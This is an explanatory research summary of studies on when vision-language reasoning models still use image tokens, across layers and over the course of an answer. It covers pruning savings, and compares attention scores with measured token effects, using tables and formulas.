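A model that writes out its reasoning can attend to the image hundreds more times. Sammani and Deligiannis tested eight such models: four sizes of Qwen3-VL, three of InternVL3.5 and one of Molmo2. Attention to the image peaked in the middle layers and early in the answer, and it was weak in the last layers throughout. They then removed all image tokens from the last 5, 10 or 15 layers for the whole answer. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent. WeMath contains visual mathematics problems, LogicVista tests logical reasoning about images, and HallusionBench asks yes-or-no questions designed to provoke errors.

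| Model (layers) | Benchmark | No removal | Last 5 | Last 10 | Last 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B (28) | WeMath | 57.13 | 55.46 | 39.25 | 30.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (36) | WeMath | 72.30 | 73.05 | 70.52 | 52.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (64) | WeMath | 74.31 | 74.54 | 74.25 | 53.91 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (64) | LogicVista | 51.56 | 51.12 | 49.11 | 25.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (36) | HallusionBench | 73.82 | 73.50 | 71.29 | 68.87 |

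Attention and removal results both suggest that models make little use of the image in the last five layers. Removing it there lowered scores by an average of 0.6 points across all eight models and four image benchmarks, and by no more than 3.4 points in any case. But direct access to the image still matters well past the middle of the model. In the 64-layer model, extending the removal from the last 10 layers to the last 15 lowered the WeMath score by another 20 points, so the model was still using the image about three quarters of the way up.

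Removing image tokens can affect answer length as well as accuracy. When they were removed from the last 15 layers of Qwen3-VL-4B, its average answer on HallusionBench grew from 109 to 268 tokens, and accuracy fell from 74.55% to 68.03%. The study reports no scores for running the model without an image or for deleting tokens at random, so we can't tell from it how much image information had moved to the text by each layer.

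For removal over time, Sammani and Deligiannis let the model read the image normally and then deleted its stored keys and values from every layer after a set number of generated tokens:

| Model | Benchmark | No removal | After 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HallusionBench | 73.82 | 73.92 | 73.61 | 73.92 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | WeMath | 72.30 | 64.60 | 69.89 | 71.67 |
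| Qwen3-VL-8B | LogicVista | 50.89 | 34.38 | 42.86 | 49.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | LogicVista | 51.56 | 27.90 | 35.49 | 45.98 |

On LogicVista, removing the image after 100 tokens lowered the two models' scores by 8 and 16 points, although attention to the image had peaked well before then. This suggests that the attention curve is a poor guide to when the models still need the image, because a low average can hide brief moments of attention that the answer depends on. The suddenness of the deletion is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. On HallusionBench, the same deletion after 50 tokens took place in at least half of the 8B model's answers and did not lower its score.

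The recovery at 200 tokens looks better than it is, because answers that end earlier never lose the image but still count in the average. Accuracy on only the answers still being generated at that point would be a fairer measure.

### Why the savings are 59% and 11%

Sammani and Deligiannis report that removal over time can save up to 59% of the prompt's tokens and removal by depth 11%, both with little loss of accuracy. The two percentages come from different formulas. With $N$ image tokens, $T$ text tokens in the prompt, $L$ layers and removal from layer $\ell$ onward, they are

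$$\text{saving over time} = \frac{N}{N+T}, \qquad \text{saving by depth} = \frac{L-\ell}{L}$$

Removal over time takes the image tokens out of every layer, so with 900 image tokens and 100 text tokens it removes 90% of the prompt. Removal from the last 5 of 36 layers leaves the image tokens in the other 31, so it can save at most 5/36, or 14%, of the image-token positions across all layers. Most of the gap between 59% and 11% therefore comes from how many positions each method can remove, and doesn't show that time matters more than depth.

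The averages are lower than these maximums because an answer counts as a saving of zero if the removal made it longer, or if it ended before a removal over time took effect. The 59% saving matches the result for Qwen3-VL-2B on HallusionBench with removal after 50 tokens, where accuracy fell from 67.82% to 66.77%. That saving begins only at the 50th token, whereas a saving by depth begins when the model reads the prompt. Neither kind of removal made the models faster.

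The reported saving for video is up to 65% without loss, but this depends on the model. On MVBench, a test of understanding events in video, removal after 50 tokens changed Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy from 39.5% to 40.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 68.0% to 62.5%. All the MVBench scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that only 200 questions were used, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

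### Ranking tokens by attention or by measured effect

Removing all the tokens tests a layer's need for the image. To test whether attention identifies the important tokens, one can compare it with the effect of removing each token separately. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correlation*, did this as part of their work on counterfactual token reduction, which prunes tokens according to how the output would change without them. They set one image token $v_i$ to zero at the input, keep everything else, and measure the change in the log-probability of a fixed word $y^*$:

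$$\text{effect}(v_i) = \left|\log p(y^* \mid \text{all tokens}) - \log p(y^* \mid v_i = 0)\right|$$

They also prove that attention weights can't determine this effect, because two heads with identical weights can differ in whether they respond to the direction of $v_i$.

How often attention and measured effect diverge in practice is an empirical question. For 200 questions, Zheng and colleagues measured the effects of 32 randomly chosen image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B and compared them with scores that are cheaper to compute:

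| Score | Rank correlation with measured effect | Share of the 8 most influential tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.25 | 40.4% |
| Gradient at an early layer | 0.59 | 67.5% |
| Same gradient with their correction | 0.67 | 73.9% |

Picking 8 of the 32 tokens at random would find 25% of the most influential ones, so attention is better than guessing but still ranks tokens poorly by influence. Zeroing a token and deleting it gave similar rankings (correlation 0.82), so the measured effects are a reasonable stand-in for real removal. The disagreement between attention and the measured effects is therefore mainly evidence that attention is a poor measure of influence.

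Some of it may still come from the reference measure. The fixed word is the model's best guess at layer 9, which matched the final model's guess in only 64% of cases. The measure also doesn't distinguish tokens that raised the word's probability from those that lowered it. The attention score is a plain average, and calibrated versions fitted to deletions, such as vStream, predicted effects on the output much better.

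Removing single tokens is also less informative when tokens are redundant. If 40 patches show the same yellow banana, zeroing any one of them changes almost nothing, though zeroing all 40 could change the answer. In *How Much Can We Prune?*, Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026) address this by starting with no image tokens and repeatedly adding the one that most raises the probability of the right answers to a sample of questions about the picture. Another AI model writes these questions, about 34 per image.

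On 180 images, keeping 20% of the tokens this way preserved 96% of Qwen3-VL-4B's full performance on separate benchmark questions, compared with 83% for the best existing pruning method. When Cho and colleagues removed generated questions that overlapped with the benchmark's, the figure fell to 91%. The search takes about half an hour per image on a high-end GPU, so it is impractical for pruning, but it shows that much of the damage from ordinary pruning comes from keeping the wrong tokens. A large loss after attention-based deletion therefore doesn't prove that the model needed more tokens.

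Measured effects can also be misleading. When Cho and colleagues used all the generated questions at every step, the selected tokens preserved only 76% of full performance, less than the best existing method. Using a random fifth of the questions at each step preserved 93% on average over three runs. They suggest that the search overfit to the generated questions when it used the full set, so a token's measured importance depends on the questions used to measure it.
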